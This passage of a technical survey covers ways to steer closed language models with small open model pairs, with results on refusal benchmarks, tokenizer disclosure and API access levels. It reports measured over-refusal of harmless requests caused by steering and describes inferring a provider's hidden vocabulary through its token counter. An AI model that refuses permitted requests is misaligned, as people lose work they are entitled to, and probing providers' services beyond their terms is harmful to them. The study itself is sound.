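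| Steered model | Vocabulary | AdvBench before | AdvBench after | WildJailbreak before | WildJailbreak after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math (mathematics) | different | 11.2 | 80.6 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (general, untuned) | different | 17.5 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| MedLlama 3 (medicine) | different | 40.2 | 91.7 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama 3 (finance) | different | 29.6 | 94.8 | 42.7 | 33.2 |
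| Qwen 3 (general, untuned) | same | 91.9 | 95.8 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Average | | 38.1 | 91.5 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

On AdvBench, steering raised refusals from 25% to 90% for the four models that needed translation between vocabularies. The average rise including Qwen 3 is smaller because Qwen 3 already refused most requests. Steering made little difference on WildJailbreak, which Chawla and colleagues explain by saying that six blended tokens can't stop harm that emerges later in an answer. DeepSeek-Math needed 20 blended tokens even for direct requests, because with six it apologized and then answered.

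These percentages are a crude measure because they only count answers containing one of about two dozen phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A classifier judged 67% of the AdvBench answers harmless before steering and 97% after. Its starting figure is higher than the phrase count's because the unsteered models often produced incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. The phrase count can also miss real refusals. When a tuned Llama model replaced the small Qwen model, only 7% of the answers contained a listed phrase, but the classifier judged over 99% of them harmless.

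Steering also made the models refuse more harmless requests. For Llama 3.1, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of acceptable requests that look suspicious. On XSTest, a similar test, they rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, but XSTest also contains some harmful requests, so part of that increase may be justified. The small model was overcautious, and averaging passes on all of a model's behavior, including its faults. Proxy-tuning would pass on only what tuning had changed, although tuning can also cause overcaution.

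Chawla and colleagues did about as well with a much simpler method, which was to start every answer from Llama 3.1 with a fixed refusal and let the model continue. The model then refused 97.7% of the AdvBench requests and 23.7% of the acceptable ones in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 94.4% and 22.3% for AlignBeam. A fixed opening needs no second model and no knowledge of the vocabulary. The experiments therefore show that translation through text works, but not that it achieves much that a fixed sentence couldn't.

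The results are also discouraging for commercial models, which have already had safety training. When Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1, the share of harmless answers on WildJailbreak fell from 62% to 52%. On the other harmful requests, the share changed by less than three points either way.

AlignBeam requires the large model's tokenizer, the ability to continue from partial text, and the large model's probabilities for up to 50 tokens at each blended step. The small model chooses these tokens, so they may not be among the few whose probabilities a service returns. But because AlignBeam averages the two models' probabilities, losing a small one has little effect. In the example above, treating the large model's 0.02 for "Sorry" as zero would change the blended score from 0.31 to 0.30. Proxy-tuning multiplies the large model's probability by a ratio,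 so replacing 0.02 with zero would rule the word out.

### Converting every model to bytes

Another solution is to give all the models the same small vocabulary of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. If a program can turn each model's next-token predictions into next-byte predictions, every model has the same 256 entries, plus a few markers such as the one that ends an answer. The proxy-tuning equation then works between models from different families.

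Hayase and colleagues built ByteSampler, a program that does this. Because of the "Hello wor" problem, it has to consider every series of tokens that the model could have been in the middle of writing, rather than just tokenize the text so far and look at what the model predicts next. For "Hello wor", these series include "Hello" followed by " world", " work", " word" or " worry".

ByteSampler arranges the possible token sequences in a tree, where each path from the root is one sequence. A path must begin with the given text, and only its last token may run past the end of that text. The path must also match how the tokenizer would split the same letters, which rules out "Hello", " wor", "ld". ByteSampler multiplies the model's probabilities along each path, then adds up the results for all paths that have the same next byte after the given text.

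Suppose that after "Hello" the model gives " world" a probability of 0.030, " work" 0.004, " word" 0.004 and " worry" 0.002, and that no other path matters. These add up to 0.040, so the next letter after "wor" is "l" with a probability of 0.75, "k" or "d" with 0.10 each, and "r" with 0.05. Once the program has chosen a letter, it removes the paths that don't fit and extends the rest.

A tree of every token sequence that spells out a 100-character text would require processing about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens. ByteSampler avoids this by keeping only the sequences that the tokenizer would produce. With byte-pair encoding, it can check a sequence by looking at each pair of neighboring tokens, and a token's boundaries depend only on a limited stretch of the text that follows. Everything before the last few tokens is therefore settled, and the tree branches only near its end. On average, ByteSampler processed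 24.2 tokens for a 100-character text, compared with 23.5 ordinarily.

Generating text this way is still slow, because the model has to run for every byte instead of every token. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes, compared with 2.85 seconds normally. But the conversion loses very little accuracy. OLMo2-1B scored 0.87 bits per character with ByteSampler and 0.85 with its own tokens, where lower is better.

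Hayase and colleagues then used proxy-tuning across two families. The large model was the untuned 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and the small pair was OLMo2-1B before and after tuning. The results, in percent, were:

| Test | Large model, untuned | Small tuned model | Large model, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
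| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

In mathematics and general knowledge, the steered model did far better than either of its components, which is good evidence that a small pair can steer a model from another family. The untuned model scored 27.8% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It had to reason without any worked examples, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the task's format, which steering corrected, more than a lack of knowledge. On open-ended instructions, the steered model only equaled the small tuned one, so someone who wanted helpful replies would have done just as well with that 1-billion-weight model alone. The experiment also didn't include a directly tuned Llama model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of tuning the method captured.

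ByteSampler needs extensive access to the large model. It calculates the probability of the next byte by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with that byte. It needs the full distribution because a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that begin with a space. It also needs the complete tokenizer, including the rules for splitting text, to determine which token sequences are valid. Finally, it must be able to run the model on specific token sequences, which isn't possible through a service that accepts only text and splits it into tokens itself.

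ByteSampler also doesn't work with every tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues list Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as supported, but not Gemma or Kimi K2. They also say that their test for valid series fails for some older tokenizers that don't use byte-pair encoding.

Phan and colleagues convert probabilities directly from one vocabulary to another, without generating text byte by byte. If one vocabulary was made by stopping the other's byte-pair encoding earlier, the conversion is exact and takes a fixed number of model runs per token. For unrelated vocabularies, the exact method takes a lot of computation, so they also offer a faster approximation. They developed these conversions for training a small model to imitate a large one, but they could also be used for steering. They also require the large model's probabilities for every token used in the calculation.

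### Refitting the small model to the large one's vocabulary

Both of those approaches do the conversion while the model is writing. The alternative is to change the small model once, in advance, so that it uses the large model's vocabulary. Only two parts of a model are tied to its vocabulary, so a program can replace them and keep the rest of the network. One is the table that gives each token a list of numbers, called its embedding, which the network takes as input. The other is the final layer, which produces a logit for each token.

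The difficulty is finding good starting values for tokens that the small model has never seen. Li, Zhang and Zong (2025), in *TokAlign*, solve this in three steps:

1. They split the same large collection of text with both tokenizers.
2. For every token in each vocabulary, they compute a list of numbers that summarizes which other tokens tend to occur near it.
3. They match each new token with the old token whose summary is most similar. Tokens that occur in both vocabularies need no matching.

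Each new token then gets the embedding and final-layer weights of its match. Further training corrects the remaining errors. It first adjusts only the replaced weights, then the whole model, so that the inaccurate new values don't disturb what the rest of the network has learned. The original method needed 5,000 training steps.

The newer TokAlign++ treats the two vocabularies as two languages and matches them using a technique for building bilingual dictionaries without parallel texts. Better matching reduced the training to 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which took about 20 GPU-hours for a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. The refitted Pythia models kept 98.6% of their original performance on average. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, refitted to Gemma's vocabulary, kept 96.5% and took about 197 GPU-hours. The method worked less well when the new vocabulary was much smaller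 than the old one, because the model then lost some of its weights.

Refitting is also possible without training. Goddard and Fernandes Neto use a donor model that already has the new vocabulary, and express its embedding of each new token as a weighted sum of its embeddings of a few tokens that both models have. In one of their examples, the Chinese word for "expert" becomes 0.166 times "experts" plus 0.163 times "expert" plus smaller amounts of six other tokens. They then apply the same weights to the refitted model's embeddings of those tokens to get its embedding of the new token. Converting about 41,000 tokens took 74 seconds on one graphics chip when each sum had 32 terms.

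This transplant preserved general knowledge much better than arithmetic. When Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter open model, received Llama 3's vocabulary, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its score on the arithmetic test GSM8K fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. Mistral NeMo's own vocabulary splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3's splits them into groups of up to three, so the model had never been trained on a token such as "123". Goddard and Fernandes Neto tested whether this mismatch caused the drop by giving a Qwen model the vocabulary of Mistral NeMo, which splits numbers the same way as Qwen's. The GSM8K score fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%.

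For steering, it is probably safest to refit the untuned small model first and then tune a copy of it. Both models would then share the errors from refitting, which would partly cancel when the program subtracts one model's outputs from the other's. Refitting two finished models separately could introduce new differences, which steering would amplify. The published tests of TokAlign and transplantation measured refitted models on ordinary benchmarks and in training small models to imitate large ones. They did not cover proxy-tuning, so it is reasonable to expect these methods to help there, but this has not been shown.

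TokAlign needs only the tokenizer from the large model. Transplantation also needs embeddings from a model with the large model's vocabulary. If the large model is closed, these have to come from an open-weight model that uses the same vocabulary.

| Connection | Large model's tokenizer | Large model's probabilities | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBeam | yes | up to 50 chosen tokens at each blended step | continuation from partial text |
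| ByteSampler | yes, with its splitting rules | full distribution for every byte | running the model on chosen series of tokens |
| TokAlign | yes | none for refitting, but needed for steering | further training of the small model |
| Transplantation | yes | none for refitting, but needed for steering | an open-weight model with the same vocabulary |

### Which companies publish their tokenizers

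Every connection in the table requires the large model's tokenizer, and companies differ in how much they reveal about theirs. OpenAI has been the most open of the large closed providers. Its public library tiktoken includes the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so Altıntaş and colleagues could include GPT-4o's tokenizer in their comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use an extended version of the GPT-4o vocabulary, so they could also be donors for a transplant.

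Google's Gemini service has a function that counts the tokens in a text. According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, the open-weight Gemma 3 models use the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so anyone could obtain the closed model's vocabulary by downloading an open one. That vocabulary would be enough for TokAlign, but it doesn't help with ByteSampler, which doesn't support Gemma's tokenizer.

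Anthropic published a tokenizer for its early Claude models. For later ones, beginning with Claude 3 in 2024, it offered a counter that estimates how many tokens a message contains but doesn't show where each token begins and ends. Some other companies sell closed models and also offer open-weight ones that come with a tokenizer, but a company's closed models may use a different one.

A company can change its vocabulary with any new model, so a tokenizer published for one version may be wrong for the next. Someone who suspects that a closed model uses a certain public tokenizer can check by running a few thousand varied texts, including code, long numbers and several languages, through both the tokenizer and the model's token counter, then comparing the counts. If the counter is exact, a single unexplained mismatch means the tokenizers differ. If all the counts match, the tokenizers are very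 likely the same, except perhaps in how they number their tokens.

A token counter can also reveal parts of an unknown vocabulary. If a string on its own adds exactly one token to the count, it is an entry in the vocabulary. Testing every entry in a large public vocabulary would take about 200,000 requests, which is tedious but feasible. This would miss any entries that nobody thought to test, and the rules for splitting text would still have to be worked out. The company's token numbers would stay secret, but a program that matches tokens by their text does not need them.

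### What a hidden vocabulary prevents

If a service returns a few of the most likely next tokens as readable text, with their probabilities, an outsider can steer the large model without knowing the rest of its vocabulary. Because the two small models are open, a program can compute the probability that each one generates any string, even a string they split into different tokens than the large model does. As in proxy-tuning, the program then multiplies the large model's probability for each returned string by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's.

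Suppose the large model's service returns "Sure" with a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" with 0.10, and the small models split these words into "S" and "ure", and "S" and "orry". The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

| Word | Large model | Small tuned | Small untuned | Ratio | Product | Share after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
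| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 10.8 | 1.08 | 0.64 |

Multiplying the pieces this way ignores other token sequences that begin with the same letters. A program can include those by running ByteSampler on the two small models, whose probabilities are fully available. The calculation doesn't use the large model's token numbers or the thousands of entries that the service didn't return.

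One limit of this method is that the small pair can choose only among the strings that the service offers. Those strings should be complete tokens with their spaces intact, because " apple" and "apple" are different vocabulary entries. In Chinese and some other languages, a token may contain only part of a character, which can't be displayed as text, so the service would have to return its bytes. The service must also allow the large model to continue from partial text. This should rarely cause the boundary problem, because the program adds only tokens that the large model proposed, and Hayase and colleagues found that models give very little probability to tokens that would make a sequence invalid.

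A hidden vocabulary is a smaller obstacle than hidden probabilities. It prevents exact conversion to bytes and makes it hard to refit a small model in advance, but a service that returns strings with their probabilities reveals enough of its vocabulary at each step to allow some steering.

If a service returns no probabilities, the vocabulary makes no difference to steering, because there are no scores from the large model to line up with the small pair's. Publishing the tokenizer wouldn't change that. The remaining methods pass finished text between the models, and each model splits the text it receives with its own tokenizer.

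## What a smaller sibling provides, and what can replace it

Even when a service returns probabilities, an outsider still needs a pair of small models to steer with. In most of the experiments described so far, the pair came from the large model's own family. A closed model's smaller siblings are usually closed too, so the outsider has to find another source for what a sibling provides.

A smaller sibling shares the large model's vocabulary and request format, was pretrained on similar text, and usually comes with an untuned version to subtract. Open families such as Llama 2 supply all of these together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Liu and colleagues write that proxy-tuning requires only a shared vocabulary and that the small pair can come from another family. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same claim in *CPT* about their own variant of the method. But both groups ran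 their main language experiments entirely within Llama 2. They are right that a shared vocabulary is enough to combine the models' scores, since a program can add any lists with the same entries, but this doesn't show that the result will be good.

### Which parts an outsider can do without

Converting the models to bytes can replace a shared vocabulary if the large model's full probabilities are available. Hayase and colleagues did this with a small OLMo pair and a larger Llama model, and the pair steered the Llama model well. Small pairs unrelated to the large model can also help choose among longer pieces of text, which a later section covers.

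Request layout is a smaller problem. Tuned models expect special markers around each request, and developers use different ones. A program can put the request into each model's own layout and then give all the models the same partial answer. But the untuned model in the pair may never have seen the markers and may predict badly right after them. Those bad predictions become part of the difference between the two models, mixed with the real effects of tuning.

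Similar pretraining between the small models and the large one probably matters less than one might expect, because the tuned and untuned small models share the same pretraining. If both overuse a phrase, the subtraction removes that shared bias. It leaves the effect of tuning, which may not suit a large model that learned from different text.

The equation needs an untuned small model, but some other steering methods don't. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets an untuned large model write on its own while its most likely token has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. When the probability falls below it, a small tuned model writes the next word, and the large model continues from there. The two models exchange whole words, so their vocabularies don't have to match.

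Nudging works because an untuned model tends to be uncertain where tuning would change its choice. Fei and colleagues looked for tokens that a tuned model ranked first but its untuned version didn't rank in the top three. A confidence threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of these places while flagging only 11% of all tokens. They also checked whether small and large tuned models made the same choices there. For Llama 2, the large tuned model's first choice was among the small one's top three in 65% to 83% of cases, depending on the test. For OLMo it was only 38% to 47%, so tuning can change the choices of even sibling models in different ways.

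The averages over eleven tests of reasoning and knowledge, in percent, were:

| Family | Large untuned | Small tuned | Large, with Nudging | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 and 7 billion weights) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27 and 2 billion) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7 and 1 billion) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On smaller samples of the same tests, Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points in all three families. Having only the tuned model from a small pair would therefore not have lowered scores in these experiments.

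### Pairs within and across families

Nudging also allows a direct comparison between siblings and strangers. Fei and colleagues guided the untuned 27-billion Gemma 2 model with three small tuned models, one of them its own sibling. The scores are in percent:

| Guide | Mathematics, guide alone | Mathematics, Gemma guided | Knowledge, guide alone | Knowledge, Gemma guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
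| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| OLMo (7 billion) | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |

The choice of model family made almost no difference in general knowledge. In mathematics, the sibling was the best guide, but it was also by far the best at mathematics, so its skill could explain the advantage equally well as its family.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested Nudging on more pairs. They took small tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, and used each to guide untuned models of 8 or 9 billion weights from all three. This gave three pairs within a family and six across families. The mathematics scores for two of the large models, on a sample of 100 questions, were:

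| Large untuned model | Alone | Llama guide | Gemma guide | Qwen guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 11 | 58 | 59 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 32 | 67 | 66 | 54 |

Each large model did as well with the other family's guide as with its own sibling. Both did much worse with the Qwen guide, but still better than with no guide.

The large Qwen model did worst when guided by the small Qwen model, which lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, covering mathematics, knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and safety. A Gemma guide raised its mathematics score by 23 points. When the small Qwen model guided the Llama and Gemma models, it raised some scores and lowered others.

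Gan and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The untuned Qwen model may have had little to gain. In the AlignBeam experiments, an untuned Qwen 3 model already refused 92% of direct harmful requests, so its pretraining probably included much of what tuning usually adds. A weak guide could then do more harm than good. But that wouldn't explain why Qwen was also the worst guide for Llama 3.1, which had a great deal to gain.

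Differences between vocabularies don't seem to be responsible, though the evidence is limited. Gan and colleagues measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the large model's 50 most likely tokens, and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark. With nine pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured whether the large model ranked the suggestion highly, rather than how many entries the two vocabularies share.

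The share of tokens written by the guide was a better warning sign. Pairs in which the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse. On the full mathematics test, the Qwen guide wrote 22% of the tokens for Llama 3.1 and 24% for Gemma 2, while the Llama guide wrote 10% for Gemma 2. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad insertion from the guide leaves the large model with awkward text to continue, which lowers its confidence and triggers the guide again. Someone choosing between several small models could measure this share on a hundred requests before running a full evaluation.

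Two attempts to repair bad pairs failed. The first, ignoring the guide once it had written 15% of an answer, lowered the mathematics scores of all four cross-family pairs tested. The second, Gan and colleagues' BlendIn method, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain points, giving more weight to the more confident model. It changed scores on the full tests by two points at most, well within the margin of error. However, replacing the Qwen guide with a Gemma one improved Llama 3.1's mathematics score by 32 points on the smaller sample.

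The safety results are hard to use. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, the Llama guide and the large Gemma model scored 10% on the sample of 100 questions and 90% on the full set. A gap that large suggests the two sets were scored differently, so the mathematics results are a better basis for comparing families.

All these cross-family comparisons use Nudging, which puts the guide's words directly into the answer. Proxy-tuning subtracts the untuned small model, which removes some of the guide's peculiarities and might make a poor choice of family less harmful. Nobody has run the same grid of pairs with proxy-tuning, and the OLMo and Llama result covers only one combination.

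The difference in size matters less than one might expect when the small model only has to supply a style of answering. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair closed 91% of the gap for the 13-billion model and 88% for the 70-billion one. Fei and colleagues found that in the Gemma 2 family, a larger guide gave barely better results than the smallest, while enlarging the model being guided helped much more. The ThinkLogit experiments on long reasoning showed that size matters more for skills, because a very small model has only partly acquired them. An outsider should therefore choose a small model by how well it performs the behavior in question, and treat its family as secondary.

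### Steering a model that is already tuned

Companies usually sell only tuned models, and this creates a second mismatch, which a sibling wouldn't remove.

The derivation of proxy-tuning shows what goes wrong. Tuning with reward r and penalty strength β multiplies the large model's probability for an answer by exp(r(*y*)/β), and the small pair's ratio supplies the same factor. If the company has already tuned the large model with a similar reward, steering applies the factor a second time:

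> L(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) × exp(r(*y*)/β) = L(*y*) × exp(2r(*y*)/β)

The result is the same as proxy-tuning an untuned model with α at 2.

An untuned model asked a harmless question about cleaning products might give "Sure" a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of −2, so it declines about 2% of the time. Safety tuning raises "Sorry" by 2 because the question looks slightly suspicious, and the model then declines 12% of the time. A small chat pair that learned the same caution raises "Sorry" by another 2. This makes the two logits equal, so the model declines half the time.

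A pair that differs only in the new behavior avoids this duplication, but it can still apply corrections for mistakes the large model doesn't make. Suppose a small model answers "no" too often on some test, and tuning teaches it to say "yes" more. If the large model had no such bias, adding the small model's correction would make it say "yes" too often.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, report results that fit this account. They tuned small models on eleven tests with short fixed answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and used them to steer larger models from the same families. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

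| Large model | Before | Proxy-tuning | CPT | Directly tuned | Small model, tuned, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion (untuned) | 55.9 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 85.3 |
| Mistral Instruct, 7 billion (tuned) | 77.2 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion (tuned) | 84.9 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32 billion (tuned) | 79.3 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 | 90.8 |

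Proxy-tuning closed 89% of the gap to direct tuning for the untuned Llama model, but only 35% for Mistral and 55% for DeepSeek, and it made Qwen slightly worse. In every family, the small tuned model did better by itself than the large model did with proxy-tuning. This comparison is imperfect because the models differ in more than tuning, and the "large" Mistral model is a newer version of the small one with the same number of weights. But all of these pairs were siblings, so belonging to the same family was not enough to make proxy-tuning work well.

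The CPT column shows that consistent proxy tuning, proposed by He and colleagues, largely fixes the problem. Like Plugin, CPT trains the small model on the combined scores, so that the small model learns adjustments suited to this particular large model. But CPT also includes the untuned small model in the combination, as proxy-tuning does. It closed 72% of the gap for Mistral and about 90% for the other two tuned models.

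CPT is expensive with a closed model because it needs the large model's scores for every training example. Xie and colleagues reduce the cost with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones at similar points, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Their program gets the large model's scores for about 1% of the training examples, chosen to be unlike one another. The Gaussian process predicts the scores for the rest, and the program queries the large model again only where a prediction is very uncertain. This method matched CPT's accuracy with less than 2% of the requests.

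The Gaussian process probably didn't learn much about the large model. When Xie and colleagues fitted it to only 2 of 8,551 examples on the grammar test, its predictions became nearly a straight line, but the steered model still did well. The researchers suggest that the approximation captures the general structure of the scores and that its errors keep the small model from fitting the training data too closely. Each test also had only a few possible answers, so the method may not work for open-ended text.

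Two experiments steered real closed models that had already been tuned. In one, Liu and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They further trained one of the two models on news articles, retrieving ten for each of 3,531 multiple-choice questions about later events. This raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and steering raised GPT-3.5's from 54.2% to 56.5%. The Llama models came from another company and had a different vocabulary, but only the answer letters A to D had to match. The pair helped a much stronger model because it contained information that the stronger model lacked. However, GPT-3.5's gain was only about a quarter of the small model's, even though the articles were chosen to fit the test questions.

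Xie and colleagues steered Qwen-Plus, a closed Alibaba model, with open Qwen 3 models. They tested it on 275 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen-Plus alone got 90.9% right. Steering with a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised this to 91.3%, or one more correct answer, and a 14-billion-parameter model raised it to 93.5%, or seven more. But the 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.4% by itself, so combining it with Qwen-Plus added only three correct answers. The method worked with only the five most likely tokens and took 31 requests during training.

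### Small models from closed providers

Some companies that sell closed models also publish open-weight ones. The best starting point for steering a tuned commercial model is a small tuned model that resembles it. An outsider can train a copy of the small model on the new behavior, then use the original and the trained copy as the pair. An untuned small model is less important than in the Llama 2 experiments, because outsiders can't access the untuned version of the closed model.

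OpenAI comes close to providing such a starting point for some of its older models. Its two gpt-oss models have 117 and 21 billion weights, of which 5.1 and 3.6 billion are active for any one token. According to *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI tuned them with a process similar to the one it used for o4-mini, a closed reasoning model. Their vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, described in the model card *gpt-oss*, extends that of GPT-4o and o4-mini with markers for the new models' chat layout. A program would have to leave out those markers when adding scores, but the tokens for ordinary text correspond. OpenAI published only the tuned versions. Its documents connect the gpt-oss models to closed models from 2024 and 2025 but can't show how closely they resemble later ones.

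The other large providers vary:

| Company | Open-weight models | Untuned versions | Documented link to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, 21 and 117 billion weights | no | vocabulary of GPT-4o and o4-mini, tuning similar to o4-mini's |
| Google | Gemma 3, 0.27 to 27 billion | yes | tokenizer of Gemini 2.0, same underlying research |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, 0.6 to 235 billion | for most of the smaller sizes | same family name as the hosted Qwen models |
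| xAI | Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, hundreds of billions | Grok-1 only | former flagship models |
| Anthropic | none for Claude | no | none |

Google and Alibaba offer the most complete sets, with several small sizes in both tuned and untuned form. The xAI models are former flagships with no small version, so they are too expensive to run as the small model in a pair. They might be more useful as open stand-ins for closed models when testing a steering method.

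Sharing a name or tokenizer doesn't mean two models were trained similarly. Companies seldom publish a hosted model's data and tuning recipe, and they can replace the hosted model while the open one stays the same. An outsider should therefore test an official sibling against unrelated small models. Gan and colleagues, for example, found that a sibling was the worst available guide for Qwen.

### Training a stand-in on the closed model's answers

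Where no suitable relative exists, an outsider could try to make one by collecting the closed model's answers to many requests and training a small open model to reproduce them. The outsider would then train a copy of this imitation on the new behavior. The difference between the imitation and its copy would show what the new training adds to a model that already answers somewhat like the closed one. A large model that has already been tuned needs this kind of pair.

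Such an imitation captures style much more easily than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the imitations had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the collected answers covered heavily. Later work has been more successful when the answers include long written reasoning, as with DeepSeek's small reasoning models, which were trained on the full solutions of its own large model. Closed services often hide or shorten that reasoning, so their customers have less to copy.

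A copy of the closed model's style might be enough for steering, but finished text is a poor source of probabilities. It shows only which token the model produced at each step, not how likely the alternatives were. To estimate a probability of one in a thousand to within about 10%, an outsider would have to sample the same step some 100,000 times. Such unlikely tokens matter because steering often works by making them more likely, for instance to begin a refusal that the large model would rarely write. Companies that train small models on their own large ones can use the large model's probabilities directly. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 describes training on the probabilities of 256 sampled tokens at every step.

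Imitation also leaves the small model's vocabulary unchanged, and it can't recover the closed model's untuned version, because all the answers it trains on come from the tuned one. A small model from another family can already be a good guide, so an imitation may be little better than an ordinary open chat model. The published experiments don't compare the two as starting points for steering.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are also an obstacle, because they restrict customers from using the companies' model outputs to build competing models. A small model that only steers the provider's service hardly competes with it, but the imitation in this procedure is a working chatbot that could answer requests by itself. Anyone planning to make one should get the provider's permission first.

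Providers have become more watchful because OpenAI and other American developers have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, which means training its own models on their outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. But to a provider, a customer who requests several hundred thousand varied answers to build a safety tool looks much like a rival collecting training data. Training a small open model on openly licensed examples of the desired behavior avoids both the suspicion and the contractual question.

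## What closed services return, what they withhold and why

Even with a suitable pair of small models, an outsider can steer a closed model only as far as its provider allows. The provider decides what to return with each answer and which parts of the generation process customers can change, and often revises these decisions when it releases a new model. OpenAI has returned fewer log-probabilities over time. Its GPT-3 service returned them for the top 100 tokens at each step, and its GPT-3.5 service for the top five. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship when it came out in September 2026, returns none.

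### Levels of access

| Level | What the customer gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | finished answers | putting advice in the prompt, rewriting answers, picking the best of several |
| Top-token log-probabilities | scores for the likeliest few tokens at each step | steering a one-token answer, seeing where the model was uncertain |
| User-set token biases | numbers of the customer's choice added to chosen logits | steering a one-token answer without seeing any scores |
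| Continuation from partial text | an answer that carries on from a given beginning | repeating a one-token step, or letting a small model write the opening |
| Visible reasoning | the model's working before its answer | checking the working, and steering it if the service can continue it |
| Full distribution | a score for every token | exact proxy-tuning, conversion to bytes, training a small model on combined scores |
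| Weights | the model itself | everything above, and direct tuning |

The table orders the levels roughly from least to most revealing, but a service can offer one level without those above it. A customer's options depend mostly on the combination of levels the service offers.

Top-token log-probabilities are enough to apply proxy-tuning to a one-token answer, such as a letter or "yes", if the service returns the token the small pair favors. In a longer answer, they also show where the large model was uncertain, which is where Nudging would let a small model write the next word. But the customer sees them only after the service has written the answer, when it is too late to change it.

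With token biases, the customer sends a list of tokens and a number for each, and the service adds those numbers to the logits before it picks a token. Proxy-tuning performs the same addition. In the soup example, the small pair's differences were −1 for "hot", +1.5 for "cold" and 0 for "salty". A customer could compute these differences on their own computer, send them as biases and ask for one token. The service would then write "cold" with a probability of 0.77, as if the customer had seen the logits and added the differences themselves. To send biases, the customer has to know the tokens' ID numbers, which is possible where the company has published its tokenizer.

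The service applies the same biases at every step of a request, so biases computed for the first token would distort the rest of the answer. To steer a whole answer, the customer must request one token, compute new biases, and send the text back for the next token. This requires a service that can continue from partial text, and it is expensive. Suppose such a service charged the same rates as OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A 500-token answer to a 1,000-token request would normally cost about 3 cents. Requesting it token by token would mean sending the growing text 500 times, or about 625,000 input tokens, which would cost $5. Discounts for repeated input would lower this considerably, but 500 requests at half a second each would still take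 more than four minutes.

Hidden reasoning adds another difficulty. Many current models reason at length before they write the answer the customer sees. By then the model has usually settled on an answer, and its probabilities for the visible text mostly reflect that. If it has settled on B with a probability of 0.999, a small pair that makes another letter twice as likely will have no effect. ThinkLogit worked by steering the reasoning. A customer can't do that with a service that hides the reasoning or returns only a summary, because the model doesn't write its answer from the summary.

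The full distribution allows everything short of changing the weights, but it is a lot of data. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per score, it takes up 400 kilobytes per answer token. A 500-token answer would therefore come with 200 megabytes of scores, while its text takes up two or three kilobytes. Even a willing provider would have a practical reason to return only the top few dozen tokens, or to do the addition on its own machines.

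### The GPT-3.5 trial

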